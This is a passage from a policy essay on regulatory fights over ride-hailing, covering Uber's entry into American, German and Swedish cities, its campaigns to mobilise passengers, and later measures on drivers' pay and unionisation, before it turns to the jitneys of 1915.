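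Extra time was most useful to groups that could try repeatedly. The states lost in 1992, failed in Congress in 2013 and won in 2018, partly because one justice had changed his mind. Time could also hurt groups that the law already favoured. Wholesalers had most of what they wanted in 2000, and the next five years gave the wineries time to bring a case to the Supreme Court. Because slow spread gives both sides time, an incumbent that starts with the law in its favour may prefer a quick decision.

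Some of the difference in how fast these trades moved online also came from laws that incumbents had won before the web existed. Few people bought new cars online directly from a carmaker because it was illegal almost everywhere, and the FTC's staff considered state bans the largest regulatory barrier to selling wine online. Online sales of airline tickets faced no such barrier.

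## Ride-hailing: the fight over legal entry, 2010 to 2019

Much like the car dealers, taxi companies had the law on their side before Uber existed. Most large American cities limited the number of taxi permits, called medallions, and protected permit holders from competitors without one. Taxi owners also had lawyers, trade associations and allies on city councils. Yet by 2019 ride-hailing was legal in 49 states. In Germany, where the taxi laws were similar, taxi companies shut down Uber's cheapest service in eleven months.

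Uber opened in San Francisco in June 2010 as a way to book licensed limousines. The threat to taxis came two years later, when its rivals Lyft and Sidecar let people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. Uber copied them within weeks and called its service UberX. By November 2017 the company operated in 257 American cities and more than 700 worldwide, according to *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018), a comparison of the United States, Germany and Sweden.

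Nationally, ride-hailing spread about as fast as internet use had in the late 1990s. The Pew Research Center found that 15% of American adults had used it by the end of 2015 and 36% by the autumn of 2018, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.4 a year, the same as the internet's. But cities made the taxi rules, and in a single city the service could become established within a few years. Uber reached New York in 2011. By July 2015 it was dispatching 25,000 cars there, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis, as Lemire (2015) reported in *Battle between NY mayor, Uber heats up on eve of vote*.

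### Opposition from the first months

The taxi trade noticed the threat quickly. In October 2010, four months after Uber's launch, regulators in California ordered the company to stop. Thelen found that established taxi firms opposed Uber immediately and intensely almost everywhere it went. For *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2025) searched news archives and found 60 taxi-industry protests in 16 states. They also counted 130 local bans in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019. The count is generous because it includes penalties for ignoring a ban and cases where a company left a city after a new rule, but it shows that the trade often succeeded at first.

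Olson's theory would predict this, since a medallion owner had far more at stake than a passenger. In New York a medallion was worth about $1.3 million in 2014 and about $250,000 two years later, according to Thelen. The price peaked three years after Uber arrived. In several other cities, too, prices levelled off soon after Uber's entry and then collapsed, and often the number of sales dropped first. So the owners started fighting well before their main asset lost value, whereas the newspaper publishers had waited until most of their classified income was gone.

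Drivers lost income as well. Gross annual bookings for full-time, day-shift yellow taxi drivers in New York fell from $88,000 in 2013 to just over $69,000 in 2016, according to figures quoted in *The Downside of Uber*, a post on the politics blog Outside the Beltway.

### Entry without permission

Early opposition failed in most American cities because orders to stop did not take the cars off the road. Uber ignored the order it received in San Francisco. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gave the name "regulatory entrepreneur" to a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Many companies lobby to protect a business that is already legal, but Uber built one whose legality was doubtful and set out to change the rules while it grew.

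Barry and Pollman (2016), in an earlier and fuller draft of the article, describe how a company opens in a city without asking permission. If officials object, it replies that the taxi laws don't cover it because it only supplies software that connects drivers with passengers. This argument only has to be plausible enough to keep the service running while lawyers and officials discuss it. When the police in Paris fined drivers for a service that a new law had made illegal, Uber paid the fines and kept advertising. In some cities it also used software called Greyball to show suspected inspectors a fake version of the app so that they couldn't catch drivers.

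Meanwhile Uber subsidized rides to grow. It usually kept 20% of each fare. In San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25% but kept drivers' pay per ride the same. On a ride that used to cost $20, the driver had received $16 and Uber $4. After the cut the passenger paid $15, the driver still received $16, and Uber lost $1. Investors covered such losses, while a local taxi company had nobody to do so. By late 2015 investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion.

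Cheap rides attracted more passengers, who attracted more drivers, and more drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted still more passengers. Each round improved the service and made it politically harder to remove. Barry and Pollman borrow the phrase "too big to ban" to describe this. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, found a similar pattern on both sides of the Atlantic, where firms took every chance to expand and show off their services to build the power they needed to change the rules.

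### Passengers as a political force

Uber's passengers were numerous but scattered, the kind of group Olson expected not to organize. Uber made campaigning much easier. It knew who they were and where they lived, and it could show them a petition as they booked a ride.

Uber first mobilized its customers on a large scale in Washington, D.C., in July 2012, seven months after it arrived there. The city council was considering a $15 minimum fare for Uber's cars. Uber gave its customers the council members' contact details, and by the company's own count they sent 50,000 emails within a day. The council dropped the idea. Uber was still a limousine service with few customers compared with the taxis, so it was able to put effective pressure on a council before it was widely used.

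Officials in Washington later said they had feared looking old-fashioned. Policymakers were "nervous about crossing these companies", according to one of the interviews in Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, and for some the main question was whether any regulation would make the city seem hostile to technology. The taxi trade had also given people reasons to want an alternative. Interviewees described Washington's taxis as overregulated, resistant to change and racist, and one recalled how they had treated his African American spouse. Some people greatly valued an app that sent a car before the driver had seen the passenger.

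Uber repeated the method elsewhere. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop operating, hundreds of customers emailed the official responsible, who spent the weekend answering them. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In Illinois, the legislature passed a bill that would have restricted the service, and 25,000 people signed Uber's petition against it in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill. In Portland, Oregon, the company gave away ice cream for a day and came away with a list of potential supporters.

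### New York's failed cap

The best-known of these campaigns took place in New York in the summer of 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic for a year. The bill would have held Uber's growth to 1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). The mayor said the streets could not absorb so many new cars. Uber's general manager in the city answered that yellow cab owners were among the mayor's biggest campaign contributors, WNYC reported in *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber* (2015).

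Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app. Customers who tapped it saw a 25-minute wait, supposedly the result of the cap, and a petition to sign. The wait shown was always the same, so it was not a real forecast. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also gave free rides to people who would attend a protest there and bought television advertisements. Governor Andrew Cuomo and the city's comptroller, Scott Stringer, both opposed the cap, as did the actor Ashton Kutcher, according to Brooklyn Magazine's *Uber Won The Battle For New York—for Now*.

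Support in the council was slipping by then, a city official told the Associated Press (*Despite Truce, Uber Agreement Keeps Tensions High at NYC City Hall*, Insurance Journal, 2015). On 22 July, the day before the vote, the administration dropped the cap in return for Uber's cooperation with a traffic study. The study was to finish by the end of November (*Statement from First Deputy Mayor Anthony Shorris*, New York City Mayor's Office, 2015), and Uber could grow freely until then. The city published its findings in January 2016 and blamed congestion mainly on deliveries, construction and tourism.

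It is hard to say how much the passengers contributed to the defeat, because the emails, the advertising and the governor's intervention all came within about a week. The 20,000 emails were also few for a city of more than eight million. The passengers may have mattered mostly because they let a governor who was already feuding with the mayor side with the public. The defeat was also temporary, since the council passed a cap in 2018.

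New York's taxi owners had won an earlier dispute. When Lyft tried to open there in July 2014 with private drivers, the state attorney general went to court, and Lyft agreed within weeks to use only drivers with city licences. Uber's drivers in the city also had licences. New York therefore never had the services with unlicensed drivers that alarmed taxi companies elsewhere, but medallions still lost four-fifths of their value. The licensing rule did not limit the number of cars that passengers could book in advance, as the city did for yellow taxis, and an app made booking nearly as quick as hailing a taxi on the street. The number of for-hire vehicles grew from about 47,000 in 2013 to more than 100,000 a few years later.

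### From city councils to state legislatures

Uber had to fight for entry city by city, and a hostile council that lost could try again. Ride-hailing companies therefore turned to state governments, which can override city rules, a step known as preemption. California's Public Utilities Commission had set a precedent in September 2013, when it legalised the services by creating a new category for them with its own requirements for insurance and background checks. By August 2016, 34 states had passed laws on ride-hailing.

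State legislatures suited the companies because there were only 50 of them, compared with hundreds of city councils, and because taxi owners had their strongest connections in city halls. The companies could also afford to hire lobbyists across the country. In 2016 Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group that campaigns against state laws that take control of ride-hailing away from cities. Together, Uber and Lyft had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Texas, Florida and Ohio barred cities from any control over ride-hailing, according to a post about the group's work on the labour-law blog OnLabor.

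In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to give fingerprints for background checks. Uber and Lyft collected enough signatures to force a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it. In May 2016, after the services had been running in the city for about two years, about 56% of voters sided with the council, and both companies left. A year later the Texas legislature preempted city regulation of ride-hailing, and they came back. The referendum counted people who rarely used the services, whereas an email campaign draws only those who like a service enough to tap a button. Some regular passengers may also have wanted the fingerprint checks.

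### What studies of American cities and states found

Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über regulation*, found that 31 of the 40 largest US cities (77.5%) had approved ride-hailing. Taxi owners and other existing interest groups limited this acceptance somewhat, but regulators still seemed to prefer the newcomers and rarely punished them harshly, even where they operated illegally. Tzur argues that passengers would not have organised on their own, so the companies organised them by making it easier and supplying the information, and then collected most of the benefit.

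Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the result "challenger capture". Economists have long used "regulatory capture" to mean that an established industry gets its regulator to serve it, which fairly describes many taxi commissions. In this case the newcomer did the capturing. Uber successfully disregarded the old rules, and politicians then wrote lighter ones for it while keeping the old ones for taxis. Passengers and drivers had little power of their own and took part mainly through others, such as the company or the lawyers who sued it. Drivers gained less than passengers did, and their claims to employment rights went to the courts.

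Wen and colleagues tested whether the user campaigns affected state policy. For each of the 50 states in each year from 2012 to 2019, they recorded whether Uber had asked its users to petition the state government and what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for ride-hailing companies. As outcomes, they measured whether the state had legalised the service and how many of four user-protection rules it had adopted: fingerprinting, a special licence for drivers, vehicle inspections by a third party, and more insurance than the companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015. Taxi companies wanted all four rules, and Uber opposed them.

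A state where Uber had run a campaign was about 4.7 times as likely to legalise ride-hailing at any given point as an otherwise similar state. This estimate comes from a Cox model, which uses the states that have not yet legalised at each point to estimate what makes one of them more likely to do so next. States with a campaign also had about 75% more of the protections than similar states without one, according to a Poisson model, the standard choice for small counts. Uber's campaigns were thus associated with the legalisation it wanted, but also with more safety protections, which it did not want. A rise of one standard deviation in the lobbying measure was associated with both outcomes Uber wanted, a nearly 50% higher chance of legalisation and about 20% fewer protections.

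These figures are hard to interpret because Uber did not choose its states at random. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental site, to predict where Uber would campaign. They then added the part of Uber's campaigning that this prediction left unexplained to their main models, so that it could account for hidden local conditions that had led Uber to campaign. This works only if the Airbnb protests have no other connection with ride-hailing laws. They make no causal claim, since a state where people are politically active over one app may well be active over the other. Timing also complicates the figures, because Uber had most reason to launch a petition when a bill was already advancing, and such bills are more likely to pass.

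They also tested four explanations for the stricter rules:

- Legislators may have realised that the public was watching. Campaigns did have larger effects on both outcomes in states where the two parties held similar numbers of seats.
- Campaigns may have drawn attention to assaults and crashes. Where newspapers had reported more on passenger safety, campaigns did less for legalisation and more for strict rules.
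- Uber may have accepted strict rules as the price of becoming legal. But campaigns also went with stricter rules among those that states passed after legalisation, which a bargain of this sort would not explain.
- Users may have asked for things that Uber didn't want. In 54% of the campaigns they could edit the message to their legislator. Only those campaigns had a clear association with stricter rules, while both kinds went with legalisation.

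The last of these is the most interesting for democratic politics, because it would mean that passengers were more than a tool of the company. But the evidence for it is weak, since nobody has read the messages and the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance. Still, Uber acted as if it had learned something. Its campaigns peaked in 2015 and then became rare, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing.

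The stricter rules did little to help the taxi trade. By 2019 only five states required fingerprinting, while ten required a special licence, ten the higher insurance and 14 the inspections. None of these four requirements limited the number of cars.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law review, argues that this kind of lawbreaking can create opportunities for "democratic feedback and dynamism". Pollman and Barry likewise think it could make it easier to take part in politics, though they warn of harm where a company's interests differ from the public's. Passengers had put up with scarce taxis for decades without any council asking them about it. The argument is good when applied to whether ride-hailing should exist, but weaker where a state overrode a city whose voters had just voted on safety checks.

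### Germany and Sweden

American cities differ, but nearly all faced the same company under similar national conditions. Thelen's comparison is a better test because Uber arrived in Germany and Sweden with the same app and much the same tactics, but the outcomes were very different.

German cities limited the number of taxis, as American ones did. Uber opened in Berlin in January 2013 with limousines, which caused little trouble. In April 2014 it added UberPop, its European service using private drivers without commercial licences. Berlin taxi companies went to court at once. Uber launched in Hamburg in July while that case was pending, and an injunction followed within days. Uber announced plans for Cologne, Stuttgart and Düsseldorf. Taxi Deutschland, a national taxi-booking service, then sued for unfair competition, and in September a Frankfurt court issued a nationwide injunction. The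 court lifted the injunction two weeks later because it no longer considered the matter urgent, but in March 2015 it ruled fully against UberPop, effectively banning the service nationwide.

The taxi companies could act this quickly because three national associations already represented them, one of which also represented public transport operators. They ran sting operations against UberPop drivers, who risked enormous fines, and this made drivers hard to recruit. Passengers therefore waited a long time even in Munich, and the service never began the cycle in which more drivers attract more passengers, who in turn attract more drivers. Uber had hardly any users to mobilise, and their emails would not have influenced a judge anyway. Ministers from both main parties criticised the company for ignoring the law. A few official bodies disagreed, including the Federal Cartel Office, which welcomed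 the competition and suggested some reform of the taxi market.

Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990, so there were no scarce permits to protect. Licensed drivers could work through Uber much as they worked through other booking companies, and many switched because Uber took 20% of each fare instead of about 35%. The head of marketing at Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed Uber. The trouble was over tax. Swedish taxis had meters that recorded earnings for the tax agency, but Uber calculated fares in its app and paid drivers from the Netherlands, so the agency could not see what they earned. Many drivers set the meter to the minimum fare of 90 kronor, however long the trip.

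The tax issue united groups in Sweden that had little in common elsewhere. Taxi firms complained that tax evasion made Uber's low prices possible. Unions cared because taxes fund most Swedish social benefits, whether or not a person has a regular job. Both groups could appeal to people as taxpayers, while Uber appealed to them as customers. After undercover operations, a court convicted 21 drivers, and Uber withdrew UberPop in May 2016. Uber kept its service with licensed drivers, and a government commission proposed letting such cars replace the meter with equipment that would report to the tax agency.

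To check her account of who was involved, Thelen collected 631 newspaper articles on the regulation of Uber up to June 2016, with 358 from three American papers, 184 from seven German ones and 89 from seven Swedish ones. Each article was coded by hand for the issues it raised, the actors it mentioned and where the dispute took place. For each country, the table shows the five actors mentioned most often and the share of articles that mentioned each.

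| Actor | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi industry | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| City governments | 28% | 11% | – |
| State governments | 12% | – | – |
| National government | – | 11% | 36% |
| Tax authorities | – | – | 28% |
| Public transport authorities | 14% | 8% | 19% |
| Unions | 15% | 4% | 8% |

The pattern matches the case histories, although newspaper coverage reflects visibility rather than power. American state governments appear in only 12% of the articles, yet they settled the fight over legal entry in most of the country. Some of their laws came after the sample ends. Others may have attracted little coverage, which would help to explain why lobbying worked so well at the state level.

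### Speed, organisation and the courts

For ride-hailing, the five facts look like this.

| Place | Speed of spread | Opponents first organised | First binding rule | Use by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% of adults had tried it by late 2015 | Within months of the 2010 launch | Old taxi laws, rarely enforced; California's new category, 2013 | Well under 15% of adults | Legal in 49 states by 2019 |
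| New York, growth cap | 25,000 Uber cars in four years | Before Uber | None in 2015 | Nearly two Uber cars per yellow taxi | Mayor dropped the cap |
| Germany, UberPop | Hardly spread | Immediately, in 2014 | Local and national injunctions, 2014 | Very few users | Banned in March 2015 |
| Sweden, UberPop | Further than in Germany | After launch, mainly over tax | Licensing and tax law already in force | Unknown | Withdrawn in 2016; licensed service stayed |

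UberPop spread slowly in Germany because the taxi companies stopped it, much as opponents had held back China's railways, so the table alone does not show that slow spread helps incumbents. The slow spread may still have protected the taxi companies' success, since there were few passengers to complain when the final ruling came. If the case had taken as long as California's regulators took to settle on their rules, about three years from the first order, the law before the judge would have been the same, but politicians might have faced many voters who wanted it changed.

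American taxi companies were organised too, so organisation alone doesn't explain the difference. But they were organised city by city, against a company that could lose in one city and keep growing in others. They also depended on officials to enforce the rules, which Tzur found they seldom did forcefully, whereas German competition law let a rival firm go straight to court. American taxi owners also sued, mostly without success. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Chicago's taxi owners that the city had taken their property by allowing ride-hailing. The court held that a taxi licence gives its owner no right to be free of new kinds of competition.

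Federalism is part of the explanation, but its effect depended on which level of government made taxi law. Germany is also a federation, and its cities issue taxi licences, but they do so under a national statute, so a court in Frankfurt could settle the question for Hamburg and Munich. In the United States, the division of powers let Uber first play cities against one another, since no mayor wanted to run the only city without the popular new app, and later ask states to overrule the cities that still resisted.

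Thelen's three countries also differ in other ways, and a comparison this small cannot separate the effects of those differences. Uber entered both Sweden and New York despite their good public transport, so transport alone is a poor explanation. But fewer people may be willing to drive strangers around for modest pay where wages are more equal, and many Germans seem to have been content with their taxis. The German taxi trade stopped private drivers from offering rides through Uber, but it still had to compete with the app because Uber eventually returned to many cities by working with licensed hire-car companies.

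## Drivers' pay and employment rights after ride-hailing was established

Most of the drivers who later demanded a minimum wage from Uber could not have opposed its arrival, because they did not yet drive for it. Ride-hailing drivers became a group only as the service spread. By the time they had common complaints, most American states had legalised the service, and the companies treated drivers as independent contractors, who have no right under American law to a minimum wage, overtime pay or a union. The drivers' later campaigns are a test of whether a group can win rules it did not get at the start, and what it must give up to get them.

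Even with a shared grievance, these ride-hailing drivers were hard to organise. Taxi drivers in Shenzhen, China, by contrast, already had close ties before ride-hailing arrived. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025), a study based on 339 interviews, reports that over 40% of them once came from a single county in Hunan province, and more than 3,000 lived in one neighbourhood. When a passenger threatened one driver, twenty others turned up within half an hour. Drivers used these ties to block roads and stop work when Didi, China's equivalent of Uber, took their passengers.

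Uber drivers have no depot, may never meet a colleague, and often leave quickly. The economist Cody Cook and colleagues studied American Uber drivers between 2015 and 2017 and found that about two-thirds stopped driving for the company within six months. Drivers who expect to quit within months have little reason to campaign for a contract that may take years to win.

Competition law was another obstacle. Employees may bargain together over wages, but independent businesses that agree on a price can be an illegal cartel. In December 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let drivers bargain collectively. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court agreed with its competition-law argument because Washington state had neither clearly authorised such bargaining nor supervised it. Seattle gave up the plan. To bargain collectively, drivers would have to win the support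 of a state government, and the companies had most of their lobbyists at that level.

### New York's second attempt

New York was the first large American city to regain some control over ride-hailing. In August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and told the Taxi and Limousine Commission to set minimum pay for drivers. The vote came seven years after Uber arrived and three years after Mayor de Blasio dropped the first proposed cap. Uber had again asked its customers to write in, and it and its rivals had offered a $100 million fund for struggling medallion owners if the council dropped the cap.

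The second attempt came after a series of Uber scandals in 2017. Traffic was slower, and several taxi and hire-car drivers, some of them deep in debt, had killed themselves in the months before the vote. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had represented yellow cab drivers since 1998, now also represented app drivers, who could draw on the cab drivers' experience. These changes favoured the second attempt, although many more New Yorkers used the service than in 2015, which should have made it harder than the first if legislators avoid upsetting users.

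Wide use may even have made the cap easier to pass. A limit in 2015 would have stopped Uber's growth while passengers were still getting used to shorter waits. By 2018 the fleet had already grown, so freezing it took nothing away from passengers. The freeze also did little for taxi owners, because their competitors kept their licences.

The pay rule took effect in February 2019. The city had hired two economists, James Parrott and Michael Reich, who worked from the companies' own trip records. They calculated that 85% of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses, which they considered equivalent to a $15 minimum wage for somebody who pays their own payroll taxes. Nobody could have made that calculation in 2011, when there were hardly any trips to study. The rule they designed was:

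minimum pay for a trip = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of their working time that drivers spend with a passenger. The formula for minimum pay divides by this rate, so drivers earn something for the time they spend waiting, and companies save money if fewer drivers sit idle. At the initial rate of 58%, companies had to pay drivers at least $23 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. At 70%, the minimum would have been about $19.

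Parrott and Reich predicted an average raise of 22.5% for drivers paid below the standard. Their follow-up study with Dmitri Koustas found that pay per trip rose in the first year. In 2019, though, the companies began locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, and they did so again in 2024, so drivers could earn a higher hourly rate but work fewer hours. The cap also made licences scarce, and a driver without one had to rent a licensed car, much as yellow cab drivers had leased medallions.

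Medallion owners did not get debt relief until November 2021, ten years after Uber arrived. After drivers camped outside City Hall and some went on hunger strike for 15 days, the city reached an agreement with the largest lender that cut each loan to $200,000. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest. By September 2022 the relief totaled over $225 million, according to Xiong and Qiao. It stopped many owners from losing their homes, but it did not restore the price of a medallion or help those who had already gone bankrupt. The lenders and the city bore the cost, and the ride-hailing companies contributed nothing.

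### Employment status in California and Britain

California went further than New York and tried to make the drivers employees. In April 2018 its supreme court adopted the ABC test in a case about a delivery company called Dynamex. Under this test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is hard for Uber to meet, because its usual business seems to be driving people around. A state law, Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), extended the test across California's employment code in September 2019, nine years after Uber opened in San Francisco.

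Uber and Lyft did not reclassify any drivers. The state and three cities sued, and in August 2020 a judge ordered the companies to comply. They announced that they would shut down in California instead, but an appeals court suspended the order hours before the planned shutdown. In November, 58.6% of voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made app-based drivers contractors again. The companies had spent over $200 million promoting it (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*), while its opponents had about a tenth as much.

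Proposition 22 also gave drivers some benefits, including a health stipend for those who drive enough hours and guaranteed pay of 120% of the local minimum wage. The pay guarantee covers only the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger. Where the minimum wage is $15, the guarantee is $18 for each hour of that time. A driver who spends 40% of a shift waiting is therefore guaranteed $10.80 for each hour of the shift, plus a mileage payment towards the cost of the car. Before the vote, Reich and Ken Jacobs estimated that the guarantee was worth $5.64 an hour after all expenses. Company-funded estimates were several times higher, partly because they measured average earnings instead of the guaranteed minimum.

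The legislature can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths majority. A judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld it in July 2024. The appeals court removed one clause, which would have made a law on collective bargaining count as an amendment, so the legislature could give drivers bargaining rights by an ordinary vote.

British drivers did better with a similar argument. Two of them, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, won at an employment tribunal in 2016, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in February 2021, nearly nine years after Uber came to London. The judges gave more weight to how the service ran than to the written contract. Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. The court concluded that the drivers were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed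 that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays but not to protection from unfair dismissal.

Within a month Uber extended these rights to more than 70,000 drivers. But it counted working time from the moment a driver accepted a trip, as Proposition 22 does, although the court had counted all the time drivers were logged in and ready to work. Uber also kept control of fares, and a minimum wage does not prevent a company from cutting pay that is above it. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers and found that hourly pay fell, and Uber's share of fares grew, after the company began varying pay trip by trip in 2023. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

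Uber also had many passengers in Britain, but it could not ask them to overturn the judgment in a referendum and would have needed Parliament to change the law. In California, users had mattered little in court but became decisive once the question went on the ballot.

### Unions for contractors

American drivers then sought bargaining rights without employee status. In June 2024 Uber and Lyft settled a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts. They agreed to pay $175 million and at least $32.50 for each hour spent on trips, and the drivers remained contractors. That November the state's voters approved a measure that let drivers form a union, 13 years after Uber reached Boston. The App Drivers Union signed up 32% of active drivers, more than the required 25%, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026). The state certified it in May 2026 to represent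 nearly 70,000 people, a figure from Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Form First US Ride-Share Union* (2026).

California's legislature passed its own law, AB 1340, in 2025, fifteen years after Uber's launch. The law addresses the obstacles that had kept drivers from organising. It states that the state's exemption from antitrust law covers them, which Seattle had been unable to do. It puts every driver in the state into a single bargaining unit, so a union doesn't have to recruit garage by garage. It also requires the support of only 30% of "active" drivers, so people who drive occasionally or have quit don't raise the number of signatures needed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, active drivers are those who, over six months, gave at least the median number of rides among drivers with 20 or more. About half of the drivers with 20 or more rides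 qualify, so a union needs signatures from roughly 15% of that group.

The state certified the California Gig Workers Union on 9 September 2026. The union represents about 800,000 drivers, according to *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification* (Kreidler, 2026).

Proskauer's *Fast Tracking Union Representation* (2025) records that Uber and Lyft supported AB 1340, the union bill. Leathley describes a deal in which lawmakers passed it together with a bill that reduced the insurance the companies had to carry. Cover for people hurt by a motorist with too little insurance fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person. The drivers' gain therefore came partly at the expense of injured passengers, who had no organisation representing them in the negotiations, and of injured drivers.

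It is too early to know what the unions will achieve. In late September, California's union was still planning to ask drivers what they wanted from a first contract. The companies have to negotiate in good faith, but Kreidler points out that workers at Amazon and Starbucks have also formed unions and still have no contract. MacDonald and Ring, whose law firm represents employers, note that nobody has yet tested these state laws in court. Driverless taxis could also reduce the unions' membership before drivers benefit much from a contract.

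### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive was meant to set an EU-wide rule for deciding whether platform workers, including ride-hailing drivers, are employees. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in December 2021, ten years after Uber opened in Paris. Under the draft, a person would count as an employee if a platform met two of five criteria, such as setting pay or supervising the work electronically. France, Germany, Estonia and Greece led the opposition, and member states twice blocked a deal.

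Belgium, which was chairing the talks, then won over Greece and Estonia by dropping the common criteria and letting each country set its own, according to EUobserver's *MEPs celebrate victory as Parliament approves Platform Work Directive*. Parliament approved this version in April 2024. Uber called it a "missed opportunity" because rules would still differ from country to country.

The final text presumes that a worker is an employee where the facts show "direction and control" under national law, and a platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption does not apply in tax, social security or criminal cases, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The rules on algorithms are firmer. A platform must tell the people who work through it how its automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them.

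Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), only four of the 27 did so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Lithuania's parliament voted the day before the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch, which wants the directive enforced.

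Estonia's law shows that a country can meet the deadline while doing little. The Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt lobbied hard against the directive. The minister responsible promised to adopt it "in minimal form" and not to force anyone to become an employee, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*. A driver who wants an employment contract must take the case to a labour dispute committee or a court, where the company has to prove that the driver is independent.

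While the bill was still a draft, Bolt said it would change nothing for the company. Estonian law already makes no presumption of employment where people choose when, where and how they work, as ERR News' *Bolt* reports. A ministry adviser thought the effect on Bolt would be large only if most of its drivers went to court together and won. The law makes each claim easier to bring, but drivers still face the same difficulty in acting collectively.

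### How much drivers recovered

| Rule | Years since Uber opened there | What drivers gained | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York cap and pay rule, 2018 | 7 | Minimum pay that counts waiting time | Employee status; guaranteed access to the app |
| New York medallion relief, 2021 | 10 | Smaller debts for taxi owners | The medallions' old value |
| California AB 5, 2019 | 9 | Employee status on paper | Reclassification in practice |
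| California Proposition 22, 2020 | 10 | Minimum pay during trips, some benefits | Employee status |
| UK Supreme Court, 2021 | Nearly 9 | Minimum wage, paid holidays | Pay for waiting; protection from unfair dismissal |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | 13 | A union | Employee status |
| California AB 1340, 2025 | 15 | A union | Employee status |
| EU directive, due December 2026 | About 15, counting from Paris | Human review of dismissals; an easier route to employee status | A common test of employment |

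Politicians may have had a second chance to respond once drivers were numerous and organised. New York is the strongest example, since an organised drivers' group helped the city get both of the measures it wanted. But the number of drivers alone does not predict the results. California had hundreds of thousands of drivers, yet the companies won the 2020 vote there, while in Britain a small group of claimants won rights for 70,000 drivers. Drivers gained the most where a city commission or a court could act and the companies had no practical way to bypass it.

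The other reading is that the companies kept the important terms and conceded minor ones. Their conduct in California supports this, since they fought employee status at the ballot box but backed a union law that left contractor status alone. Their support for the union law is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were also getting cheaper insurance. Valdez calls the wider pattern "contentious compliance", in which a firm adapts to rules only as much as it must to stay in a market and keeps fighting them.

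A legal analysis described in *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, found that in most European cases the person won worker status, and the platforms then changed how they organised the work. Finland's highest administrative court ruled that couriers for Wolt, a food-delivery company, were employees. Wolt announced that it would still treat them as self-employed, according to Eurofound's *The Finnish Supreme Administrative Court recognises Wolt couriers as employees*.

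The second reading fits more of the cases, though New York's pay rule is too costly to the companies to count as a marginal change. The unions could also change the balance if they win contracts. None of these rules could cover the early years. Some drivers later received back pay through lawsuits and settlements, but turnover was so high that most of the people who drove for Uber in 2014 must have left before any of the protections arrived.

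## Jitneys in 1915 and rental scooters in 2018: fast spread, fast regulation

A century before Uber, a similar service spread even faster in Los Angeles. On 1 July 1914, a car salesman named L. P. Draper picked up a passenger in a Ford Model T and charged five cents, the same fare as a streetcar. People soon called these cars "jitneys", slang for nickels. Within about four years, most American cities had driven them off their main routes. In 2018, San Francisco took about ten weeks to regulate rental scooters. Both cases suggest that spreading quickly does not protect a service from regulation.

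### The jitney boom

Few drivers copied Draper at first. Los Angeles had about 30 jitneys in October 1914 and nearly 1,000 by mid-November, according to a May 1915 article by the journalist Will Payne, cited in The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney’s Fate?* (2015), which had first run in the same magazine. Many men were out of work that autumn, and they could buy a second-hand Model T on easy terms. They drove along the streetcar lines at rush hour, filled their cars with people waiting at the stops and got them downtown sooner than the streetcar would. Jitneys also spread quickly in Dallas, which had none on 1 January 1915 and 259 on 27 March, according to Southern California Rapid Transit District's *Analysis of Jitney Operation in Los Angeles* (1983).

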